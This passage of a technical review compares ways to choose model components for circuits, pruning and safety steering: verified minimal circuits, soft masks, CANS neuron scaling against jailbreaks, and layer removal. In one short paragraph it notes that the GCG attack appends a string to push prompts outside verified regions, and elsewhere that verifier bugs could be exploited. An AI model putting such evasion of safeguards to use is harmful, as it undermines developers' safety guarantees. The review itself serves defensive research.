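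A locally minimal circuit can contain useless parts. Suppose three components compute ReLU(x), −ReLU(x) and x, and the model adds their outputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, removing any one of them changes the result. But the first two cancel, so removing both leaves the result unchanged.

This problem disappears if faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single pass through the components then produces a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotone if it requires both kinds of robustness and two conditions hold. First, the region used for patching must contain the region used for inputs. Second, combining activations from different inputs must still give a pattern that some input in the region could produce. The second condition is hard to meet because neurons that read the same input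 tend to vary together.

A subset-minimal circuit stops working if any of its components are removed, but a different circuit may still be smaller. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer by either of two routes, one through components 1 and 2 and the other through components 3, 4 and 5. A search that tries to remove components in numerical order deletes 1 and 2 and must then keep 3, 4 and 5, so it returns a circuit of three components when two would be enough.

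### Finding the smallest circuit with hitting sets

Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the full model unfaithful. If faithfulness is monotone, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. A collection of components that does this is called a hitting set, and every hitting set is also a faithful circuit. The smallest circuit is therefore the minimum hitting set.

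In the two-route example, no single component is a blocking set, because removing one leaves the other route intact. Removing one component from each route breaks both, which gives six blocking sets of size two:

{1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {2, 5}.

Components 1 and 2 each hit only three of the six, and components 3, 4 and 5 each hit two. No single component hits all six, so the smallest circuit needs at least two. Components 1 and 2 together hit all six, so {1, 2} is the smallest circuit.

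Because the routes aren't known in advance, the algorithm uses the verifier to test removing single components, then pairs, then triples, and records the blocking sets. A MaxSAT solver called RC2 then finds the minimum hitting set. In a MaxSAT problem, some logical conditions must hold, and the solver satisfies as many of the others as it can. If the verifier confirms that the hitting set is faithful, it is the smallest faithful circuit. Otherwise, the algorithm may have missed some larger blocking sets, but the size of the hitting set is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If a simpler search has found a faithful circuit of that size, that circuit is as small as possible.

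The researchers tried this only on the MNIST network, with 50 images considered one at a time. Testing groups of up to three neurons took thousands of verifier calls per image, run on 14 parallel workers. For some images the hitting set was faithful, and some circuits from the simple search matched the lower bound. For the others, the smallest circuit size remained unknown.

The duality also works in the other direction, which is closer to what a safety intervention needs. A minimum hitting set of all faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set, meaning the fewest components whose removal disrupts the behaviour. In the example, this is any pair with one component from each route, so the method handles the backups that make greedy selection fail. However, removing a blocking set guarantees only that the output can differ from the original by more than δ somewhere in the region. Showing that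 the removal stops harmful compliance on every harmful prompt, as a developer would want, requires a separate proof.

### Obstacles to using these proofs for language models

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Cohen and Stricman repaired at most 162 parameters, and Hadad and colleagues selected from at most 72 components. Current verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues describe transformers as a major remaining challenge. The exact ReLU encoding doesn't cover attention, which multiplies activations together and applies exponentials, so a verifier must approximate these steps with bounds.

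The unlearning method CLUE gives its SAT solver a logical description of the model's circuits instead of encoding the model's arithmetic. This makes the problem much smaller, but the result does not guarantee anything about the model's behaviour over a region of inputs.

Small input regions are also a poor match for text. An image looks the same after a slight change to every pixel, but a user changes a prompt by replacing or adding whole tokens. The GCG attack, for example, appends a string that can take the input far outside a small region around the original, so a proof about small changes to a prompt's internal representation would not rule out such an attack.

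Mistakes in the verifier are another risk. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) warns that attackers might exploit them to undermine the verifier's guarantees. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a separate program can check, but these proofs tend to be extremely large.

The hardest obstacle is stating the property to verify. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes a safety specification as a set of inputs together with a condition on the outputs. "Refuses harmful requests" provides neither in a form that a solver can use. No known formula describes all harmful requests, and whether a response is a refusal depends on the meaning of the whole text. A developer could instead require a refusal word to be the most likely first token for inputs near a fixed list of prompts, but a model can meet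 that condition and then give dangerous instructions anyway.

One way around this is to learn the conditions from the network. *Prophecy* (2025) infers rules from neuron activations, and the repair tool NNrepair uses such rules as its specification. For refusal, the learned rule would have to identify harmful requests correctly. If it missed some, a repair could satisfy the rule and still leave the model answering those requests.

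## The case for soft masks and gradients

Formal verifiers can prove statements about small networks, while gradient methods can search much larger ones but prove very little. A developer can train a soft mask's entries as if they were weights. A single backward pass estimates how a small change to each entry would affect the objective, whereas greedy selection needs a separate run of the model for every candidate.

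### How a soft mask works

An entry of 0.3 needs a meaning. Yan and colleagues define it as a mixture:

output of component i = (1 − xᵢ) · (its own output) + xᵢ · (a replacement).

In their work, the replacement comes from running the model on a second prompt, for example one with "he" in place of "she". For pruning, the replacement would be zero. The component's own output already reflects any changes to earlier components, so the derivative with respect to xᵢ depends on the rest of the mask. A gradient ranking calculates these derivatives once, on the untouched model, while training a soft mask recalculates them after every step and so accounts for interactions between components.

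This can help with backup heads. In the earlier four-head example, heads 1 and 2 are backups for each other, and ablating head 3 or head 4 reduces the harmful behaviour by 5 points. One smooth function that gives the right reduction for every selection of up to two heads is

x₁x₂ + 0.05x₃ + 0.05x₄.

With all entries at 0, the derivatives are 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so a gradient ranking picks heads 3 and 4, just as greedy selection does. With all entries at 0.5, the derivatives are 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, and training moves towards the backup pair. A real model may not respond this way to two half-ablated heads.

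The relaxation also solves the earlier three-component example from integer programming, in which ranking removed the worst pair. If the mask entries can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and must add up to 2, the lowest objective value is 1.475, at the mask (1, 0.1, 0.9). Rounding gives components 1 and 3, the best pair, with an objective value of 1.5. Every 0/1 mask for a pair is also a permitted soft mask, so no pair can have an objective value below 1.475.

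### A penalty that pushes entries towards 0 or 1

Without a penalty, training has no reason to produce a small mask or one that is easy to round. Yan and colleagues therefore minimise

1/(1 + S(x)) + λ₁ Σ xᵢ + λ₂ Σ xᵢ(1 − xᵢ),

where S(x) is the metric they want to raise.

- The first term falls as S(x) rises. S(x) itself can grow without limit, which would make the gradients unstable.
- The λ₁ term charges for every selected component, so it keeps the mask small.
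- The λ₂ term is zero when an entry is 0 or 1 and largest when it is 0.5, so it discourages in-between values.

The two penalty terms have a combined slope of λ₁ + λ₂(1 − 2xᵢ) for entry i, so they push the entry down if it is below ½(1 + λ₁/λ₂) and up if it is above. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001, as in one of the experiments, this threshold is 0.55. If λ₁ is at least as large as λ₂, the penalty pushes every entry down, and only a component's contribution to the metric can keep it in the mask.

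Every mask entry starts at 0.5, and both penalties grow steadily during training. After each pass through the data, the algorithm rounds the mask at 0.5 and stops if the rounded mask contains at most k components. When the researchers removed the λ₁ term, the mask never became small, and when they removed the λ₂ term, the selected heads had less effect.

### Comparison with greedy selection and ranking

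Yan and colleagues compared the soft mask with top-k selection, greedy selection and the best of 1,000 random masks. They replaced the selected heads' attention weights with the weights from the prompt that uses the other pronoun. The score is the relative change in the odds of an anti-stereotypical continuation over a stereotypical one, so 0.233 means the odds rose by about 23%. The table gives scores on WinoGender, a set of 44 sentences about occupations, with 40% of the heads selected. Running times in minutes are in brackets.

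| Model | Best random | Top-k | Greedy | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.010 (2.2) | 0.013 (0.2) | 0.014 (3.6) | 0.014 (0.4) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.037 (3.5) | 0.044 (0.5) | 0.050 (23) | 0.049 (0.8) |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.173 (7.2) | 0.205 (2.8) | 0.237 (357) | 0.233 (1.6) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.128 (13) | 0.168 (9.5) | not run to the end | 0.192 (2.4) |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.098 (25) | 0.188 (29) | not run to the end | 0.212 (3.5) |
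| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.038 (29) | 0.044 (13) | not run to the end | 0.050 (3.2) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.418 (21) | 0.366 (10) | not run to the end | 2.449 (1.9) |

On GPT-2 medium, the soft mask achieved 98% of the greedy score and was 229 times faster. Choosing 40% of 384 heads greedily takes about 47,000 evaluations, each over the whole dataset. Top-k selection takes 384 such evaluations. The soft mask takes at most 15 passes through the data, although each pass includes a gradient step, which takes more compute.

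Greedy selection scored at least as high as the other methods in every comparison where its run was completed. Its lead was larger on WinoBias, a similar set of 160 sentences, than on WinoGender. On GPT-2 medium, again with 40% of the heads, greedy selection scored 0.420 in nearly 17 hours, the soft mask 0.404 in five minutes and top-k 0.388 in eight minutes. The soft mask closed only half the gap between top-k and greedy selection, compared with almost nine-tenths on WinoGender. The researchers left out runs that would have taken more than two days, so it is unknown how far the soft mask falls short of greedy selection on the larger models.

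Safety interventions usually select far fewer than 40% of the heads, and the differences between selection methods shrink as fewer heads are selected. With 10% of the heads selected on GPT-2 medium, the WinoGender scores were 0.191 for top-k, 0.203 for the soft mask and 0.208 for greedy selection.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B are uneven. On WinoGender, top-k did better with 10% of the heads, scoring 0.450 against 0.366 for the soft mask. At 40%, the top-k score fell to 0.366, below even the best random mask, so adding heads that looked useful alone made the selection worse. The soft mask's score rose gradually to 0.477 at 30%, then jumped to 2.449 at 40%. On WinoBias, the soft mask scored higher at every size, with 0.752 against 0.279 at 10% and 2.747 against 0.415 at 40%. Interactions between heads clearly matter in this model, but the fivefold jump on WinoGender was measured on only 44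 sentences, so it is weak evidence of how much they matter.

The scores for neurons are even harder to interpret. On sentences about professions, selecting up to 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons gave a score of 103 with top-k and 68 million with the soft mask. The score compares the odds of "he" and "she", so a change this large probably means that one pronoun became almost impossible in some sentences. The study set no limit on lost utility, so it can't show whether the model still wrote normally. For factual recall, the paper reports values of up to 21,156 for a metric it defines as a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

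When the researchers put heads and neurons into a single pool, the method chose almost only neurons, even for very small selections. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 neurons by their count and only 384 heads, and the neurons' combined effect was much stronger. Treating all the neurons in a layer as one component solved this. A developer who mixes components of different sizes has to decide how to group them or how much each should count toward the size limit, because the optimiser will select whatever best improves its objective within that limit.

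### What rounding can cost

A soft mask can achieve a much lower objective than any 0/1 mask. Suppose a developer must remove exactly one of three components and wants to minimize the estimated objective ½xᵀHx, where x is the fraction of each component removed. H has diagonal entries 2, 4 and 4, with H₂₃ = −3.9 and the other interactions zero. Removing component 1 gives a value of 1, and removing either of the others gives 2. The best soft mask is about (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) and gives 0.02, because the effects of half-removing components 2 and 3 almost cancel. Rounding that mask removes component 2 or 3 entirely, which gives 2, twice the value from removing component 1.

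Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, introduced an earlier soft-mask method, Desiderata-based Component Masking (DCM). They wanted to find the components of LLaMA-13B that look up the value of x in problems such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". They trained the mask to meet two requirements:

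- Replacing the selected activations with those from a prompt with a different x should change the answer to match that prompt.
- Replacing them with activations from a prompt that has a different operation, such as subtraction, should leave the answer unchanged.

The method selected nine heads and one feed-forward block out of 1,640 components. On new problems, the selection met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. When the researchers trained the mask on the first requirement alone, these figures were 93% and 11%, and the method mostly chose late feed-forward blocks. The same could happen in a safety intervention whose objective rewards the target behaviour but omits utility. A later study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), used DCM because it needs less computation than testing components one by one and can find components that work together.

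Davies and colleagues report that rounding the mask usually had little effect, which they attribute to their sparsity penalty. Yan and colleagues found that DCM left many entries near 0.5 on the gender-bias task and often missed the required selection size. DCM's penalty pushes entries toward 0 but, unlike the λ₂ term, does not push large ones up to 1. Both findings may be correct for their own tasks. However, Yan and colleagues inferred the loss due to rounding from the entries' distance from 0 and 1, which is weaker evidence than comparing the metric before and after rounding.

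Even when rounding works, different soft-mask methods can select different components. Yan and colleagues applied their method to the same arithmetic task and model with a budget of ten components. It chose eight heads and two feed-forward blocks, but DCM chose only five of those heads.

### Pruning with a convex relaxation

In pruning, the relaxed problem can be convex, which means that every local minimum is also a global one. Roux and colleagues use this property to choose which weights of a language model to keep. For each weight matrix W, with recorded inputs X, they

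minimise ‖WX − (M ⊙ W)X‖²

subject to the entries of M lying between 0 and 1 and adding up to at most k.

Here an entry of 1 means that the weight stays. They solve the problem with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which starts from an existing 0/1 mask and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current soft mask and build the 0/1 mask that keeps the k weights it favours most.
2. Move the soft mask part of the way towards that 0/1 mask. The fraction is 2/(t + 2) at step t, counting from zero.

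Each step is therefore a top-k selection with fresh scores. After 2,000 steps, the method keeps the k weights with the largest entries.

Compared with the Wanda ranking and a variant of it, the relaxation reduced the error in the layers' outputs by 20% to 40% on average, and by up to 80% in some layers. But a lower layer error did not reliably produce a better model. The researchers had to protect some of the weights that Wanda ranked highest and let the optimiser choose only among the rest. These are the perplexities with 60% of the weights removed, where lower is better:

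| Model | Wanda | Relaxation, nothing protected | Relaxation, some weights protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.5 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 11.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 11.4 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.5 | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5 | 22.5 | 18.0 |

With no weights protected, the relaxation did worse than Wanda on five of the six models. With some protected, it did better on five, but the last column uses the best protected share for each model, which ranged from 10% to 90% of the weights kept. With 50% of the weights removed, the two methods performed nearly the same on most models. At 50% removal, *SparseSwaps*, which never uses a soft mask, also greatly reduced layer error but barely improved perplexity, so the relaxation is not the only cause of the mismatch between layer error and perplexity.

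Roux and colleagues prove a bound on how far the rounded mask can be from the best 0/1 mask. One part of the bound comes from stopping the optimiser early and the other from rounding, and only the first shrinks as the algorithm runs longer. For a row of d weights with 60% removed, the rounding part is about 2.2 × λ_max × d, where λ_max measures the curvature of the error. Deleting every weight in the row produces an error of at most λ_max × d, so the bound guarantees nothing at this level of pruning. In the experiments, the rounded masks improved on Wanda's, but their layer error always stayed slightly above that of the soft masks.

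### A hard limit inside the optimiser

Another way to avoid a damaging final rounding step is to enforce the budget throughout. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this for steering. Its method, DSI, works on what the paper calls neurons, which are single numbers in the outputs of attention heads. The paper's models have between about 70,000 and 147,000 neurons.

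DSI first measures how much each neuron's average activation changes when the prompt contains ten solved examples of a task instead of none. It multiplies each change by a gradient to estimate the change's effect, and starts with the n neurons that have the largest estimates. An optimiser called ZeroFPR then adjusts a separate strength for each neuron to make the correct answer more likely, while keeping at most n strengths nonzero. Like the pruning algorithm CHITA, it takes a gradient step and then sets all but the n largest values to zero. A neuron can enter the selection late if it becomes useful in combination with others.

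The tests covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list of three words. Ernst and colleagues compared DSI with function vectors, a dense steering method that adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer. They also tested a ranking that selects the neurons with the largest estimated effects and gives them all one shared multiplier. Each cell shows average accuracy on tasks whose answer is absent from the prompt, then on tasks whose answer appears in it:

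| Method | Neurons changed | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 2%, 28% | 4%, 3% | 1%, 12% |
| Function vectors, best layer | whole stream | 57%, 63% | 33%, 43% | not applicable |
| Ranking | 64 | 66%, 73% | 53%, 65% | 72%, 74% |
| DSI | 64 | 89%, 98% | 87%, 98% | 86%, 96% |
| Ranking | 2,560 to 4,096 | 84%, 85% | 80%, 83% | 88%, 85% |
| DSI | 2,560 to 4,096 | 90%, 99% | 89%, 99% | 89%, 99% |

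DSI changed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons and still did much better than function vectors. Its advantage over ranking was largest with 64 neurons, so optimisation mattered most when few neurons could be changed. But DSI also sets a separate strength for each neuron, while the ranking uses a single multiplier. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing better neurons and how much from better strengths.

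These tasks require a short answer, and Ernst and colleagues scored only its first token. They also tested DSI on AxBench, in which a model must work a given concept into its responses. DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods on this benchmark when it changed as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. They did not test refusal or any other safety behaviour.

### Scaling every neuron instead of selecting some

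An intervention that can change components by degrees may not need a 0/1 mask. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the activation of every feed-forward neuron j by its own factor αⱼ, where αⱼ = 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. Unlike most work on soft masks, it targets safety behaviours directly and includes utility in the optimisation problem.

Let Δⱼ = αⱼ − 1. The problem is to

maximise Σ gⱼΔⱼ

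subject to ½ Σ (Fⱼ + λ)Δⱼ² ≤ ε.

The gradient gⱼ estimates how much scaling neuron j helps the target behaviour. For safety, the researchers measure this by the log-probability of refusal phrases such as "not ethical" in the model's own responses. Fⱼ estimates how much scaling the neuron disturbs the model's predictions on ordinary text. The small constant λ prevents extreme changes to neurons with a tiny Fⱼ, and ε is the limit on total disturbance. The solution is a formula:

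αⱼ = 1 + c · gⱼ/(Fⱼ + λ),

where the constant c uses up exactly the permitted disturbance. For safety and toxicity, the method then limits each factor to between 0.25 and 1.75. It builds the factors into the weights, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

The table compares CANS with a simpler method that ranks neurons by the gradient and scales a subset of them equally. Each cell gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour, then average capability on three benchmarks, both in per cent:

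| Behaviour and model | Unmodified | Gradient-ranked subset | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, Llama-3-8B | 14.0, 68.9 | 1.3, 60.3 | 1.0, 65.3 |
| Successful attacks, Qwen3-4B | 15.5, 74.5 | 1.5, 71.6 | 1.8, 73.4 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.3, 36.5 | 17.0, 36.2 | 16.5, 37.9 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.2, 74.5 | 4.3, 72.8 | 1.0, 75.0 |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8, 73.1 | 3.3, 68.8 | 0.8, 73.0 |
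| Hallucination, Qwen3-4B | 32.5, 74.8 | 30.0, 74.4 | 29.8, 74.9 |

In every case, CANS matched or nearly matched the ranked subset on the target behaviour and preserved more capability. It lost at most 3.6 points of capability, for safety on Llama-3-8B, where the ranked subset lost 8.6. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Wu and colleagues report each steering method at the strength that gave the lowest rate of the unwanted behaviour.

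These results support using continuous strengths and an explicit penalty for lost utility, but they don't show that modelling interactions between neurons helps. Fⱼ comes from the diagonal of a larger matrix whose other entries describe pairs of neurons, and CANS drops those entries to save memory. Each neuron's score is then its benefit divided by the lost utility, much like the ratio that Pochinkov and Schoots used to rank neurons for unlearning. CANS uses the score to set how strongly to change each neuron, rather than to choose which neurons to change.

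CANS therefore weakens the case for discrete selection when a developer only needs to change the behaviour. It is less useful when the developer needs a small set of components, for example to inspect them or to decide which weights further training is allowed to change.

### Local minima, schedules and metrics without gradients

The objective is usually not convex when it involves running the whole model, so gradient descent can stop at a mask that is only locally best. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find the global optimum. It also lacks the bounds that greedy selection has for submodular objectives. The failure is easiest to detect with a budget of one, because trying every component finds the best choice. On DistilGPT2 with WinoBias, the best single head scored 0.013 and the soft mask's choice scored 0.012. Ernst and colleagues restart their optimiser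 ten times from slightly different strengths to find better selections, which multiplies the computation. They used only two restarts for the larger AxBench experiments.

The penalty can create local minima. If λ₂ is large, an entry that starts on the wrong side of the dividing line may never cross it, even if the metric favours crossing. Yan and colleagues found that strong penalties at the start led to worse selections, so they increase the penalties gradually. They also searched for suitable values of λ₁ and λ₂ in each setting. The budget k does not appear in the penalty, so a developer may need several training runs to get a selection of the right size, and the time for one run understates the total. For DCM, Davies and colleagues trained masks with different penalty strengths to find one that selected about ten components.

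Gradient methods also need a metric that changes smoothly with the mask. Many safety metrics don't, because the model generates text by choosing one token at a time, and a classifier then judges the response. Wu and colleagues replaced the attack success rate with the log-probability of refusal phrases. In their tests, changes in this proxy explained 93% of the variation in attack success, but it would work less well for behaviours with no typical wording. Wu and colleagues suggest that one marked phrase may provide too little information about hallucination, which depends on what the model knows.

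Greedy selection and simulated annealing need only the value of the metric, so they can use the classifier's decision directly, but they must run the model for every candidate mask. A developer can also combine the approaches. The small networks that Dasu and colleagues trained to predict bias from a mask are differentiable even though the bias metric is not, so gradient descent could also use them to search for a mask. The result would depend on how accurately those networks predict the effects of masks unlike the ones they were trained on.

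## Does choosing components together give a better result?

When the effect of changing several components together differs from the sum of their separate effects, ranking can miss the best selection, though it may still come close. Most of the evidence about how close it comes is from compression, where researchers remove whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. A pair of studies on gender bias is more closely related to safety.

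### Testing every selection of layers

A model has so few layers that researchers can sometimes test every selection. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, divided each of four models into 14 to 20 groups of two layers. They removed every combination of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model, which gave about 53,000 pruned models. They compared the rise in loss from each removal with the sum of the rises from removing the same groups separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between the two was 7% of the average rise with two groups removed and 25% with six. In Qwen3-1.7B, it grew from 21% to 50%.

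The interactions followed two patterns. Each model had three to five critical groups, usually near the start, and removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. Removing a second critical group did little further damage because the model had already failed. Among the other groups, removing two that were close together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone. This effect shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers.

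The second pattern is bad for ranking because the groups that matter least individually tend to be neighbours. With four groups removed, ranking by individual loss gave a perplexity 33% above the optimum in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above in Gemma-3-4B. SLEB, a greedy method that removes one component at a time and tests the pruned model after each removal, found the exact optimum for 13 of 20 budgets.

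Quadratic surrogates built from measured pairs are inaccurate under the first pattern. Suppose there are three critical groups, and removing any one, any two or all three raises the loss by 5. Each pair then has an interaction of −5, so a pairwise model estimates the increase from removing all three as 15 − 15 = 0 instead of 5. In the experiments, the selections that looked best under such a model had perplexities 189 to 226,000 times worse than the true optimum. A surrogate that describes interactions badly can therefore do far more harm than one that ignores them.

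Su and colleagues also tested a repair that replaces each run of adjacent removed layers with a linear map. The map absorbs much of the interaction between neighbouring layers, so the best selection becomes one continuous block or close to it. They compared ranking with a greedy search that applied the repair to every candidate. With the same repair, ranking gave 21% higher perplexity than greedy search on average over eight settings, but it tested only 34 pruned models per selection, compared with 303 for greedy search. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks was 46.5% with ranking and 48.1% with greedy search, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the perplexities.

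Ranking even clearly beat the greedy searches on one benchmark, MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions, so guessing scores 25%. Block influence, a score from an earlier method called ShortGPT, ranks layers by how little they change their input. With a quarter of the layers removed using this ranking, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.1% and Qwen3-14B scored 68.4%. The greedy searches, which minimised loss on Wikipedia text, removed middle layers that MMLU depends on, and the resulting models scored between 24% and 28%.

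*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared several search algorithms with one-shot ranking on the same calibration setup (the data and objective that guide the selection). The complex searches improved performance only marginally and produced similar selections. This is hard to reconcile with the 581% gap in Gemma-3-4B, but the gap in Qwen3-1.7B was far smaller, so the benefit of searching may depend heavily on the model and the score.

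### When a lower total error gives a worse model

*EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding up scores can rank selections in the wrong order. Removing some attention and feed-forward blocks from Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.5 to 188, but also removing further blocks lowered it to 24. If every removal has a positive error score, the larger selection must have the higher total, even though it gave the better model.

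They found the same problem in quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Minimising the sum of the layers' errors does not help when the errors do not add. A method based on dynamic programming chose how many bits to give each layer to minimise this sum, at an average of three bits per weight. In all three models tested, this gave a higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than using three bits everywhere. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 29.0 instead of 12.2, although the optimised version scored one point higher on average across reasoning benchmarks.

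These failures occurred under heavy compression. When Sieberling and colleagues removed small random sets of layers from Llama-3-8B, the average perplexity from removing each layer separately strongly predicted the result of removing them together. The relationship weakened as the sets grew. With 8 to 12 of the 32 layers removed, scores based on how much each layer changes its activations predicted the result poorly.

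Their own method, EvoPress, is an evolutionary search. In each round, it creates variants of the current selection by swapping a few removed components with kept ones. It tests all the variants on a little text, retests the best ones on more, and replaces the current selection if a variant does better. Each test runs the pruned model and measures how much its predictions differ from the original model's, so the search doesn't rely on a surrogate formula. In a case with 8,008 possible selections, EvoPress found the best one after testing 56. The researchers prove that the search converges quickly for additive objectives, which sorting already solves.

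For Llama-2-7B, they compared EvoPress with SLEB and with a ranking by the perplexity after removing each layer alone. The table gives perplexity on web text, which is 7.0 for the full model, and running time on one graphics card:

| Share removed | Ranking | Greedy (SLEB) | EvoPress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10.4 (8 min) | 8.8 (70 min) | 8.7 (58 min) |
| 25% | 14.1 (8 min) | 12.0 (122 min) | 12.0 (44 min) |
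| 37.5% | 26.1 (8 min) | 20.9 (159 min) | 19.9 (53 min) |
| 50% | 87.4 (8 min) | 58.6 (184 min) | 40.1 (31 min) |

Both searches beat ranking at every level, but EvoPress had a large lead over greedy selection only when half the model was removed. EvoPress could remove attention and feed-forward blocks separately, while the ranking removed whole layers. This explains only a small part of its advantage over the ranking. In Mistral-7B with a quarter removed, restricting EvoPress to whole layers raised its perplexity from 12.0 to 13.0, compared with 19.3 for the ranking.

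The choice of score could matter far more than the choice between ranking and search. With a quarter of Llama-3-8B removed, ranking by perplexity gave a perplexity of 20.8 on web text, better than the 22.8 from EvoPress, which uses search. Ranking by block influence gave 11,590.

### Removing layers with a binary program

Jansen, Rausch and colleagues applied the quadratic surrogate to whole layers in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization* (2026). They multiplied the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks by a gate, set to 1 in the original model. They used gradients on 2,048 texts to estimate H, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the gates. To remove M layers, they minimised xᵀHx over the masks x that select exactly M layers.

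The same Hessian can be used for every value of M. The texts came from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of synthetic data for training assistants. With 12 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers removed, the MMLU score was 71.8% using these texts, 63.0% using real chatbot conversations and 27.1% using Wikipedia.

Like many earlier methods, the program omits the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. Including it lowered Qwen3-14B's MMLU score from 71.8% to 25.4%. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the gradient puts too much weight on individual layers and hides their interactions. However, their printed formula subtracts this term, whereas a Taylor expansion adds it, so the sign may have caused the drop.

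Solving the program was fairly easy. A single H200 graphics card checked all 5.59 billion ways to remove 12 layers from Qwen3-14B in about 3.5 hours. Checking all 29 billion ways to remove 8 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B took about two days. There are 2.7 × 10¹⁶ ways to remove 16, which is too many to check. For cases like this, the researchers used tabu search, a local search that temporarily forbids reversing recent moves. It finished in seconds and found the true optimum in every case they also checked exhaustively.

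They compared the program with ranking by block influence, using the same calibration texts. Each cell gives the Llama-3.3-70B score with joint selection, then with ranking, both in per cent and without retraining:

| Layers removed | MMLU | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | BBH (hard reasoning) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 76.7 |
| 8 of 80 | 81.8, 81.8 | 64.1, 64.3 | 68.6, 68.6 | 82.6, 90.1 |
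| 16 of 80 | 80.7, 81.5 | 61.4, 59.6 | 61.3, 67.5 | 60.6, 74.9 |
| 24 of 80 | 79.5, 80.9 | 46.0, 56.0 | 55.2, 61.1 | 0.0, 9.6 |
| 32 of 80 | 76.6, 59.3 | 39.0, 48.0 | 51.4, 53.4 | 0.0, 1.4 |
| 40 of 80 | 76.9, 54.0 | 34.9, 28.1 | 48.8, 34.7 | 0.0, 0.0 |

The researchers describe ranking and joint selection as on par with up to 24 layers removed, and their MMLU scores were nearly equal over that range. But ranking was already well ahead on school mathematics with 16 layers removed, and it did better on all six of the study's benchmarks with 24 removed. With half the layers removed, joint selection led by 23 points on MMLU, but both models were so badly damaged that neither could solve any of the mathematics problems.

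The two methods also chose nearly the same 40 layers to remove. Ranking removed layers 37 to 76. Joint selection removed 36 of these, but kept layers 37, 38, 39 and 42 and removed 29, 77, 78 and 79 instead. Exchanging these four layers changed the MMLU score by 23 points.

With 12 layers removed from Qwen3-14B, joint selection scored 71.8% on MMLU and ranking scored 61.6%. One round of retraining narrowed the gap to 69.3% against 66.0%. Joint selection also stayed ahead on BBH, but ranking scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on the other four benchmarks. Ranking also did slightly better overall when the researchers removed 8 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it. With half of that model's layers removed, ranking scored higher on MMLU after retraining, and joint selection did better at mathematics.

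The best mask under the surrogate was often not the best in practice. In a mixture-of-experts model from Nvidia, removing the surrogate's top-ranked pair of attention layers left the model unable to solve any problem in AIME25, a mathematics competition. Removing the different pair selected by block influence had the same result. With the surrogate's eighth-best pair removed, the model solved 81% of the problems, close to the original's 89%. Jansen and colleagues recommend testing several good candidates, and they selected theirs by hand. A ranking such as block influence could also supply near-ties to test, but they tested only one selection from it in each case.

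These comparisons change both the score and the selection method. Block influence measures how much a layer changes its input, while the binary program uses derivatives of the loss. Ranking layers by the diagonal entries of the binary program's Hessian would isolate the value of including interactions between layers.

### Removing attention heads that contribute to bias

Research on gender bias is a closer comparison to safety because it aims to change the model's behaviour. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) introduced a ranking method called FASP, which removes each attention head in turn and measures the change in bias and perplexity. FASP then protects the share γ of heads that matter most for perplexity, ranks the rest by their effect on bias and prunes those that contribute most to it. A γ of 0.3 worked best in five of six models.

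FASP reduced gender bias by between 8% in Llama-2-7B and 39.5% in the smaller of two GPT-Neo models. Ranking heads by bias alone often reduced bias further but raised perplexity too much, so it helps to keep the protected group from being removed. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of removing several heads are not additive, but they found that assuming so was effective in practice.

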